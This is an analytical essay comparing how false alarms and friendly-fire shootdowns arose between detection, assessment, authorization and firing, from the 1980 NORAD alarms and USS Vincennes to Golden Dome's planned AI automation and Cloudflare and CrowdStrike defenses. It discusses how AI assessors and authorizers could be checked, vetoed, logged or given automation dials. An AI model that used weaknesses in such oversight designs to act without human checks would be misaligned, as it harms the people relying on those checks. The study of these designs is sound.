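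Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were essential under the stress of an attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgment. An option to declare that the equipment was behaving strangely and could not be trusted would have suited both June alarms. An AI authorizer likewise needs a third answer besides yes and no, and a rule for what the actuator does when it receives that answer.

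The missile counts NORAD sent in June were easy to doubt. They jumped from 2 to 200, and one screen reported that 220 missiles had already hit the country while its operators were unharmed. If NORAD had sent an AI model's assessment instead, a model that misread its data could have produced a coherent account of an attack, with launch sites, flight paths and likely targets, and sent the same account to every command post. Of Hart and Goldwater's three clues, only the lack of sensor detections would have remained.

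The nearest precedent for that case is the false alarm of November 1979, when software displayed a coherent but false attack on NORAD's own screens. Officers still rejected it within minutes because the direct sensor feeds contradicted it. If the same AI model also filtered those feeds, officers would lose that check as well. In June 1980, SAC could telephone NORAD and learn that its screens were clear. A call would help much less if NORAD's staff were looking at the same model's conclusion and did not know how the model had reached it.

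Podvig (2025) counts false alarms from early-warning systems among the nuclear incidents that could most plausibly lead to the use of weapons, and warns that the danger rises sharply in a crisis. Officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. Everyone on the conference call would share that expectation, so their errors would become more correlated when independent judgment matters most. AI models might be steadier, but a model that receives intelligence about rising tension will also, reasonably, judge an attack more likely.

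The president was also under time pressure, with perhaps three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation if the aim was to launch before Soviet missiles landed. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that plans for launching under attack, which became firmly established in the late 1970s, weakened an older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

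Odom wanted to remove the deadline instead of speeding up the decision. He proposed command posts and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A defense that can survive the first attack has time for slow checks. The hospital could similarly keep copies of its records where no worm can reach them, so that waiting for a second assessment does less harm.

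### No real attack to miss

The Soviet Union never attacked, so the record contains no nuclear attack that the chain could have missed. A warning system that rejected every alarm would have had the same perfect record in those eighteen months. NORAD correctly answered "no" to all seven false alarms before 1978, but those answers don't show how quickly it would have said "yes" to a real attack.

The record also provides little evidence about how likely the upper levels were to act wrongly, because only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference. Even if each conference had a 50% chance of wrongly going on to the president, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four did. The 147 possible threats are better evidence about the duty officers, but those cases varied widely in difficulty, and most of them probably looked much less like an attack than the November 1979 display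 did.

The early stages were practiced on real missile launches. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, pointed out that the satellites recorded launches almost every day, including American and Soviet ones, so the military knew a good deal about the satellites' reliability. In March 1980 the sensors detected real launches and the officers correctly worked out where the missiles had come down. The later stages were practiced only in exercises, so nobody knows how a president would have used the few minutes available, or how many crews would have turned their keys.

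A real attack might also have come during a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater reported "an air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that followed stray data, but they had no answer. An enemy who knew about the faulty messages could have tried to cause them.

Each false alarm, even an accidental one, gives officers a reason to doubt the next. After the June alarms, Brown wrote to Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false warnings lead anyone to ignore a real one. SAC's new instruction to wait for direct sensor data or for NORAD to express confidence in a warning made another needless alert less likely, but simultaneous failures at NORAD and in the direct feeds could now hold back the bombers.

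## Accident investigations in air defense

No false alarm in the American nuclear chain led to a launch, but air defense crews have fired on aircraft that posed no threat. Official investigators examined four such incidents between 1988 and 2024 and established much of what the sensors showed, what the crews believed and who could authorize firing. The cases involve all three hand-offs, but the worst failures came before anyone gave permission to fire.

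### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system, for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

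| Time (UTC) | What the sensors showed | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", following a standing instruction for flights from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,000 feet | An operator reports an identification code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional command that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles |
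| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, above 11,000 feet and climbing | A crew member soon begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly throughout. The false identification arose between detection and assessment. An operator had aimed the ship's identification equipment at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the ship's query, and the operator attributed the reply to the airliner. Several crew members also thought the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14. The operator there denied it, although Fogarty believed the alert had probably come from that room.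 If the denial is true, one mistaken reading looked to the crew like two independent ones.

The hand-off from assessment to authorization then failed too. Captain Will Rogers was directing the gun battle and relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him, who relied on a crew member calling out range and altitude. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude. A glance at his own console would have shown the adviser that the aircraft was climbing, but he told Rogers it was diving toward the ship. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person expecting an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation.

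Rogers had authority to fire and first learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He also asked the regional commander, who agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The commander had no time to verify the identification, so his approval relied entirely on the report it was supposed to check. The hospital's authorizer likewise provides no independent check when it receives only "worm, 90 percent" and always agrees.

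The steps between authorization and launch added no check. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted the request, because a colleague kept entering the wrong command. The software enforced the correct order of commands, but nobody used the delay to recheck the altitude.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, he argued that an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings, and that nobody can double-check every report in combat. He was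 right that a climb does not prove an aircraft harmless. But the adviser had 20 to 30 seconds to check one number on his screen, and an AI authorizer could read the same number from the radar's records almost instantly.

### Two allied jets classified as missiles

In the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, by contrast, a machine made the wrong assessment and people accepted it. Patriot, an American system of ground-based missile batteries, was meant to stop ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriot batteries also shot down an American and a British fighter in March and April 2003, killing three people.

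The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that restriction did not protect the pilots because it applied only to targets the system recognized as aircraft. A policy gate has the same weakness when it relies on the assessor's labels. For instance, the hospital's ban on isolating intensive-care servers works only if the gate has its own list of those servers.

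The board found three shortcomings. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had little access to data from other radars, and some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An operator with authority to stop a launch therefore had little evidence or encouragement to do so, and was under more pressure to defer to the software than participants were in the survey experiments on aircraft identification.

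SpaceNews summarized the findings as a case of too much autonomy. That is fair, but the designers gave Patriot that autonomy because people would be too slow to respond to a heavy missile attack. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

Conditions in Iraq were very different from those the designers had in mind. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With up to 62 batteries watching, the board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce a few wrongful classifications. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because real threats were rare, friendly aircraft made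 up two of the 11 targets it engaged.

The full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't include a timeline of either shootdown or how long the crews had to act. The summary is therefore better evidence about the system's design than about the decisions of the people running it.

### A message that never arrived

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defenses on high alert but left the airspace over Tehran open. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) combines Iran's official account with other evidence, some of it classified.

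According to Iran, soldiers had moved a mobile missile launcher that night and failed to realign it, so its display was off by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport on a heading of 309 degrees. World of Aviation, citing Iran's report, wrote that the launcher's equipment showed a heading of 056 degrees, as though the aircraft were approaching from the southwest.

| Tehran time | Event |
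|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off with civilian and military clearance |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator begins to treat it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | By Iran's account, the operator tries to report the target, but the message does not reach the coordination center |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires without an answer |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

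An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. In the official timeline, the first launch came 43 seconds after the first assessment and 20 seconds after the attempted message.

Only the coordination center could authorize a launch. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752* quotes Iran's report as saying that an operator who cannot reach the center and has received no order to fire may not fire. The launcher did not enforce this rule, so the operator could fire by disregarding it. American missile crews, by contrast, needed a code from outside before they could launch.

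The lost message was also the best chance to correct the display. Janes (2020) notes that the center had cleared the airliner for takeoff four minutes earlier and might have recognized the alignment error. Iran's report describes the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorized launch as separate failures. It concluded that the aircraft would not have been targeted unless all four had occurred, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

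Canada's investigators thought Iran's account put too much blame on one operator. They found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, but they couldn't confirm that he ever tried to send the message. They saw no evidence of jamming, and thought an overloaded network or overworked staff might explain a communications failure. If so, the failures were less independent than Iran suggested, because the high alert that made the operator expect an attack may also have overloaded the people who were supposed to check his judgment.

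The Canadian team also argued that the launcher's commanders should have noticed the misalignment earlier. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752 that day, four of them after the launcher's reported move. On a misaligned display, those four would also have seemed to come from the southwest. If the operator had followed the stated procedure, he would have asked about them, and his commanders could have compared his reports with the flight schedule. Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would explain why nobody noticed. The team considered that unlikely for a unit preparing for an imminent attack.

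*Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian report, adds that a joint civil and military center had civilian radar data and the details of Flight 752. Iran never explained how, or whether, that information was supposed to reach the launcher. Iran's only safeguard that covered the flight was requiring military approval for each departure. The military learned about the airliner through that process, but the soldiers who could shoot it down did not.

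### Friendly jets labeled "unknown"

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, along with inquiries into three other accidents on the same deployment.

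Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how a cruiser's crew mistook two friendly jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and lacked the information that would have corrected the mistake. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share what they see, had failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. and had been unreliable for weeks. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also had faults that the strike group had largely left unrepaired. Some messages from returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

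This was mainly a failure between detection and assessment. The sensors registered real aircraft, but the assessors lacked the data that distinguished a returning jet from a missile, and they didn't know they lacked it. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. A crew that knew about the fault might have looked for other evidence, such as a radio call to the carrier. The hospital's assessor would also need to know whether a log was empty because nothing had happened or because the logging had stopped.

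The problems began well before the night of the accident. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and not every unit received the plan for defending the returning aircraft. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, had poor awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it.

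Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the display had labeled a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain on duty did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy had these orders available in 2024, whereas American nuclear officers in June 1980 had no simple way to announce that an alarm was over.

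Air Force Times reports that investigators found the watch captain "did not negate" the engagement. The wording suggests command by negation, in which subordinates proceed unless a superior stops them. Rogers had also used this arrangement on the Vincennes. It saves time, but it makes action the default when the superior is confused, distracted or slow. A divided chain that uses it needs a stop command that any component with good evidence can send straight to the actuator, so that the evidence doesn't have to go back through the same people who made the mistake.

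### The failed hand-offs compared

| Case | Where the chain failed | Default on silence | Effect of more separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Mainly assessment to authorization, after a false code entered between detection and assessment | Act: the crew took unanswered warnings as a sign of hostility | Helpful if a second assessor had read the radar data; useless or harmful if it only added another person to relay reports |
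| Patriot, 2003 | Assessment to authorization, with weak links to other sensors | Act: a friendly aircraft whose identification signal failed had little other protection | Helpful against aircraft; possibly harmful in a heavy missile attack |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Assessment to authorization by Iran's account, then a launch without permission | Hold back, but the operator acted | Helpful if the launcher had required a permission code; harmful if a real attack had come during the same outage |
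| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Detection to assessment, then a late order to stop | Act, unless a superior intervened | Helpful only if the added reviewer had better identification data |

The target's failure to respond was as dangerous as silence within the chain. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate sent repeated warnings over distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy after takeoff to monitor them. An aircraft with a faulty transponder or a busy pilot looks the same as an enemy that refuses to answer. The hospital's assessor could similarly mistake an overloaded server's failure to answer a query for a sign of infection. Servers are more likely to be overloaded during an outbreak, whether or not the worm has infected them.

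On the Vincennes, Rogers would have done better to trust the computer over his crew, whereas the Patriot operators would have done better to doubt theirs. A second, independent source would have helped in both cases. For Rogers this was the altitude reading a few feet away, and for the Patriot crews it was another radar's track of the same aircraft.

### Did too much division cause the accidents?

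In Iraq, over Tehran and in the Red Sea, the people firing lacked information that others on their own side had. This could reasonably suggest that these defenses were too divided, and that a single system with all the data would not have fired. The evidence supports the point about information. Flight 752 would probably have survived if the launcher's screen had shown the airport's departures.

However, the functions were hardly divided when the missiles launched. The launcher near Tehran detected the airliner, assessed it and fired, and its operator made the authorization decision that belonged to the center. A Patriot battery with poor communications with its headquarters was nearly as self-contained. Both defenses consisted of many complete systems that could each fire alone, so they were closer to Sah and Stiglitz's error-prone polyarchy than to a divided chain.

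On the Vincennes, Rogers had weakened an existing division of responsibility without removing any of the posts. He had moved the main responsibility for judging air threats from the ship's own air-warfare coordinator to the adviser at his side, and an inexperienced officer had taken the coordinator's post. The adviser also had to keep the regional command informed by radio. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty found that these duties reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft independently, and Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check.

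The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and made a separate assessment that it was no threat. Some of his crew identified it as a civilian flight. Fogarty's timeline records the frigate warning the airliner by radio, but no message telling Rogers the captain's conclusion. A channel for disagreement between the two ships might have prevented the shootdown. Comparing the two captains is not entirely fair to Rogers, though, because the captain of the Sides based his judgment partly on how far the aircraft would pass from his own ship.

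Connecting everyone to one picture can also spread mistakes. On the Vincennes, an operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on a shared screen, and other crew members repeated the label over the internal voice circuits. After that, the only objection Fogarty recorded came from an officer who stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The shared label made the crew's errors more alike, although sharing the altitude reading would have exposed one of them.

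The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot batteries to receive much more data from other systems, and it wanted operators to have more control over what the batteries did. The two changes depend on each other. An operator who can veto a launch but has no outside data can only guess when to do so, and outside data will not stop an automatic launch unless someone has the time and authority to act on it.

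The usefulness of this remedy depends on the time available. Rogers had minutes, in which another ship could have answered a question. The Iranian operator waited 20 seconds, which might be enough for a computer to match a track with a flight plan but is very little time for an overworked officer. If the target had been a cruise missile, a launcher locked until permission arrived might have failed to defend the city. The case for a lock is strong beside a busy international airport, where nearly every aircraft is harmless, and weaker at a remote base under attack.

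### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start from a disaster and work backward, so they rarely count the times the same chain worked. The day before the Vincennes shootdown, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned off an Iranian F-14 without firing. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area in 1988, and American ships there seldom had reason to consider firing at one. Nine departures from Tehran passed safely on the morning of the Flight 752 shootdown. It is unclear from Iran's account whether the coordination center correctly identified some of them for the launcher's operator or whether he never saw them. The hand-off would appear more reliable in the first case.

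Without such counts, an investigator can show that a hand-off failed but not how often it fails. A practice found in every accident may be just as common when things go well. For example, naval crews pass information by voice in nearly every engagement, so voice reports would appear in most accident files even if they were harmless. Of the four investigations, only the Patriot summary gives the number of friendly sorties and successful intercepts needed to estimate a rough error rate.

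Reports on wrongful actions also omit missed threats, which can affect later decisions to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. The United States then revised its rules to clarify that commanders need not wait for someone to shoot at them first. Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had both the attack and the new rules in mind when an unidentified aircraft approached a year later. Designers who studied only the Vincennes would favor more checks before firing, while those who studied only the Stark might favor fewer. They need both kinds of case, along with uneventful ones, to set a threshold.

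The investigators' employers also had a stake in the results. Crowe wrote that Iran was mainly responsible for the loss of Flight 655, although an American ship shot it down. The Canadian team considered Iran's accident board not independent enough of the government. The Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Recordings can correct some of this bias. One supervisor on the Vincennes remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty concluded that it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, while falling toward the water. But the ship's system kept no recoverable record of what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles, so investigators had the least evidence about the people who made the decision. An AI authorizer could log every item it consulted.

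Early findings deserve particular caution. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reported that US Central Command attributed the loss of an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026 to friendly fire. Two days after the crash, Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that the military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft and that the pilot had ejected. Those statements identify a wrongful action but not the hand-off that failed. In 1988, Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving at high speed outside its air corridor. After Fogarty's investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor, at a lower speed than Crowe had announced.

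## Missile and cyber defenses now in operation or being built

Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is building over its own territory, may include Aegis cruisers and Patriot batteries, the systems that fired on harmless aircraft in three of the four accidents. President Donald Trump ordered the program in January 2025. It is meant to stop ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, and its managers have promised the first capabilities for the summer of 2028. Most of it is still a plan. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that further tests depended on money Congress had yet to approve. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reported that a former Pentagon official warned the program may not outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. Computer networks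 already have defenses that detect and block attacks without waiting for a person.

### Who does what in Golden Dome

The Pentagon has not published the shield's design, but official statements and contract notices give an outline that covers all four functions.

| Function | Existing or planned parts | What AI is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites; radars on land and at sea | Combine readings from many kinds of sensor |
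| Assessment | Space Force warning crews; a data system called ApexR | Tell closely spaced objects apart and score each alert for confidence |
| Authorization | Operators, who choose how much to automate | Recommend which weapon should engage which missile, or decide it |
| Actuation | Ground-based interceptors, Patriot, Aegis and lasers; perhaps interceptors in orbit | Carry out the engagement and assess the damage |

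Separate organizations are responsible for building and running the Golden Dome missile shield. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026), an office under General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force develops the system. Joint Task Force-Gold, led by an Army general, will direct its operation for Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland.

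Guetlein expects AI to work at nearly every stage. He said in August 2026 that the system has to gather all the sensor data, interpret it quickly, pick the best weapon for each threat, fire and then assess the damage, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Aerospace America reported that ApexR is his office's tool for the first two steps.

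Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a separate Pentagon request for an AI assessor that would combine video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score. It must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The same alerts would go to analysts who approve each step, to supervisors who can intervene and to fully automated systems. Analysts need evidence to disagree with a score, although an automated system can act on the score alone. In 1979, officers who heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence" had no way to check the claim.

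Guetlein wants no seams between the different weapons and says that "it all needs to be one system". A divided chain needs seams because they let one component stop another. But his goal conflicts with a divided chain only if the weapons share authority as well as data. Sharing data would fix a weakness, since Patriot crews in 2003 lacked other radars' tracks and the crew of the Gettysburg lacked the data that marked returning jets as friendly. In slides described in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), the Pentagon goes further and promises "any sensor, any shooter". If one sensor's report could trigger any weapon, a single false track could reach every battery at once.

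Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but argue that its contracts have paid for sensors and interceptors, and not for the rule that connects them or a test of that rule. They want the government to specify the decision layer and have a neutral contractor fit everyone's equipment to it, because a single supplier would be a single point of failure. Their complaint seems a little too strong, since a consortium of nine companies already works on the command network and the 2026 tests concentrated on it. But even a network that delivers a track to a weapon in a second still needs a rule for when the weapon should fire.

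They also describe two failures of the kind that reports on mistaken shootdowns leave out. In December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. In January 2024 an attacking drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, at the same time as a returning friendly drone. No one fired at the attacking drone, and it killed three American soldiers. The confusion at Tower 22 arose between detection and assessment, and was roughly the reverse of the one on the Gettysburg. The Langley flights also exposed a gap in authorization that better sensors alone would not have filled.

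Some smaller defenses hardly divide the functions at all. The Marine Corps' mobile anti-drone system combines a radar, cameras and jamming equipment, and can also carry missiles and a gun (Defense One, 2025). Anduril has a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous. The system's crew is the main check between detecting a drone and shooting at it, so more autonomy would weaken that check more than it would in a defense that divides the functions among several machines.

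### What the 2026 tests covered

The program held its first two large tests in 2026, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons on a larger scale than any earlier test. Guetlein said both tests showed that the command system, sensors and weapons would be effective against current threats, but that the White Sands test was "a fraction" of what the program must deliver by 2028.

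Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a more sweeping account of a June test, probably the same one. In a statement quoted in The Debrief's *Golden Dome Advances with Deployment of New Counter-Missile Capability* (2026), he said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" incoming drones and cruise missiles. If "autonomously" applies to every step, the test had no separate authorizer. But Hegseth also praised the troops who took part, so a person may have approved the shots. Axios' *Pentagon leaders observe laser-weapon tests in New Mexico* (2026) reported on the leaders' visit that week, but the Pentagon released few technical details.

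Hegseth's claim that the system defeated every threat is evidence only about missed threats. He did not say how many harmless objects the system correctly left alone, and few airliners or returning fighters fly over a closed test range. Patriot would have passed a similar test in 2003, the year it shot down two friendly aircraft.

### A dial between people and machines

Guetlein said in August that operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". In a speech on 14 September, quoted by Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning that a person has to approve each engagement, and become more automated as a threat accelerates. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One that moving people "on the loop", where they watch the machine and can step in, could cut a crew from a dozen to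 two.

The dial changes what a person authorizes, from each individual shot at the lowest setting to a whole class of shots in advance at the highest, where the assessor's finding leads straight to a launch. At the settings in between, a supervisor can veto a shot, so failing to veto out of slowness or confusion counts as consent, much as it did for the watch captain on the Gettysburg.

The level of automation also determines what a shield does when it loses contact with its operators. If an attack cuts the link, a shield under full human control holds its fire, while a fully automated one keeps shooting. Operators would want the shield to keep shooting during a real attack but hold its fire if the link failed when there was no attack, so the system needs a way to distinguish the two situations.

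The best argument for automation is how little time there is to intercept a missile. Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for an American Physical Society meeting, estimates that this phase lasts about 170 seconds for a typical long-range solid-fuel missile and 150 seconds for one fired at Seattle from the nearest Russian base. The system probably could not fire an interceptor until 45 seconds after launch, even automatically. In the Seattle case, that leaves at most 105 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight.

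A pause therefore increases the number of interceptors needed. Suppose an interceptor flies at constant speed, so that the area it can cover grows with the square of its flight time. A chain that takes 20 seconds to decide, like the hospital's, leaves 85 seconds of flight and needs about one and a half times as many interceptors as an instant decision. A chain that takes 60 seconds leaves 45 seconds of flight and needs more than five times as many. This is only a rough estimate, but the added expense would be large. Orbiting interceptors already account for $743 billion, or about 60 percent, of the cost of the Congressional Budget Office's notional shield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

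The case for automation is stronger in a large attack, when the command system has to assign interceptors to hundreds of missiles. Each interceptor can be used only once and is within range only briefly. In *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, Sherman (2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, believes the system must make such decisions without human input. Breaking Defense (2026) also describes AI as important for passing tracks to interceptors in near-real time.

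The dial also has an advantage over a permanently automated defense. In peacetime nearly everything in the sky is harmless, so having a person review each case prevents many wrongful actions with little risk of missing an attack. During an attack, a larger share of the tracks are real threats, and delay does more harm. But war does not always raise that share by much. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003, so full automation was a poor choice against anything that might be an aircraft, however intense the fighting.

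Gopalaswamy and Dant accept the need for speed, but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and what happens once an adversary learns what moves the dial. A large false alarm shows the same signs as a fast-growing attack. An operator who believed NORAD's false display of November 1979 would have turned such a dial all the way up, but a shield that fired only at tracks from its own sensors would have found no targets. False tracks in the sensor network would be far more dangerous, because they could both turn up the dial and give the shield targets to fire at.

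A mistaken interception is much less harmful than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still start a conflict if an interceptor destroyed another country's satellite launcher, which looks much like a missile while its engines burn. The physicists warn in their abstract that automation and short decision times raise the risk of firing by mistake. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* also objects that software now makes important choices in space before any accountable person can reconstruct them. A good log would partly address that objection, but only after the interceptors had been launched.

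As a remedy, Gopalaswamy and Dant propose rules written in advance and rehearsed. They point to Israel, where a radar detection can set off a public warning in seconds with no person in the chain. A false siren only sends people to a shelter for some minutes, so the warning system's success is weak evidence that the same method would be safe for weapons.

American missile warning is a closer precedent. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles at Israel in April 2024, Space Force crews tracked the missiles and identified their types before sending out the tracks. Some warnings were late or named the wrong type. Before Iran's second attack in October, commanders let the system release tracks by itself in one specific situation, and warnings during that attack were much faster. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to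 Golden Dome*, said they first made sure the change would not lead them to "mistype that there's an attack against North America".

That rule based the amount of automation on the harm a mistake could do, while Guetlein's dial, as he has described it, depends on the speed of the attack. A design could use both by giving each region and type of target its own dial, letting the highest settings expire after a few minutes, and requiring evidence from a sensor outside the firing chain before anyone raises a dial to those settings. The person who moves the dial would then be a genuine authorizer, because the decision would be small enough to judge and some of the information would come from outside the system about to be released.

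### Blocking a flood in three seconds

Computer network defenses have been highly automated for years. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, runs an automatic defense against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Its servers sample passing packets and look for features that the suspicious ones share. A program tries many combinations of those features and picks the one that matches most of the attack while sparing ordinary traffic. Once the number of matches passes a threshold, the server installs a rule that discards every matching packet, and it removes the rule after the attack ends.

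Cloudflare detects and blocks floods of raw network traffic in up to three seconds on average, and floods of web requests in up to 15 seconds, according to its documentation. In May 2025 attackers sent 37.4 terabytes of data to one of its customers in 45 seconds, a record at the time. The company says its defense blocked the flood in 477 data centers without human involvement. If an official had needed a minute to approve the response, the attack would have ended before the approval came.

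Cloudflare's system performs detection, assessment, authorization and actuation itself, so there is no independent check between any of these steps. Its safety comes from limits on what it can do. It can discard packets that match a narrow description at Cloudflare's own servers for a limited time, but it can't shut down a customer's machines or change their data. The customer authorizes the response in advance by choosing how sensitive the rules are and whether they block traffic or only record it. A mistaken rule blocks some legitimate visitors until it expires.

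The hospital could limit its fastest defense to similarly minor actions and use the full chain only for drastic ones. This would help against a worm like Slammer, whose packets were all alike, but would do little against one that logs in with real passwords.

### An update that stopped 8.5 million machines

A defender that can change its own software everywhere at once can harm customers even if each of its responses is narrowly limited. CrowdStrike's security program Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where it can detect and stop malicious activity. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new signs of an attack, and at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty one.

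CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, found that the new file required Falcon to examine 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon had not needed to read it. This time it read a location outside the list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the same mistaken assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

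CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Many could not start up well enough to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it examined.

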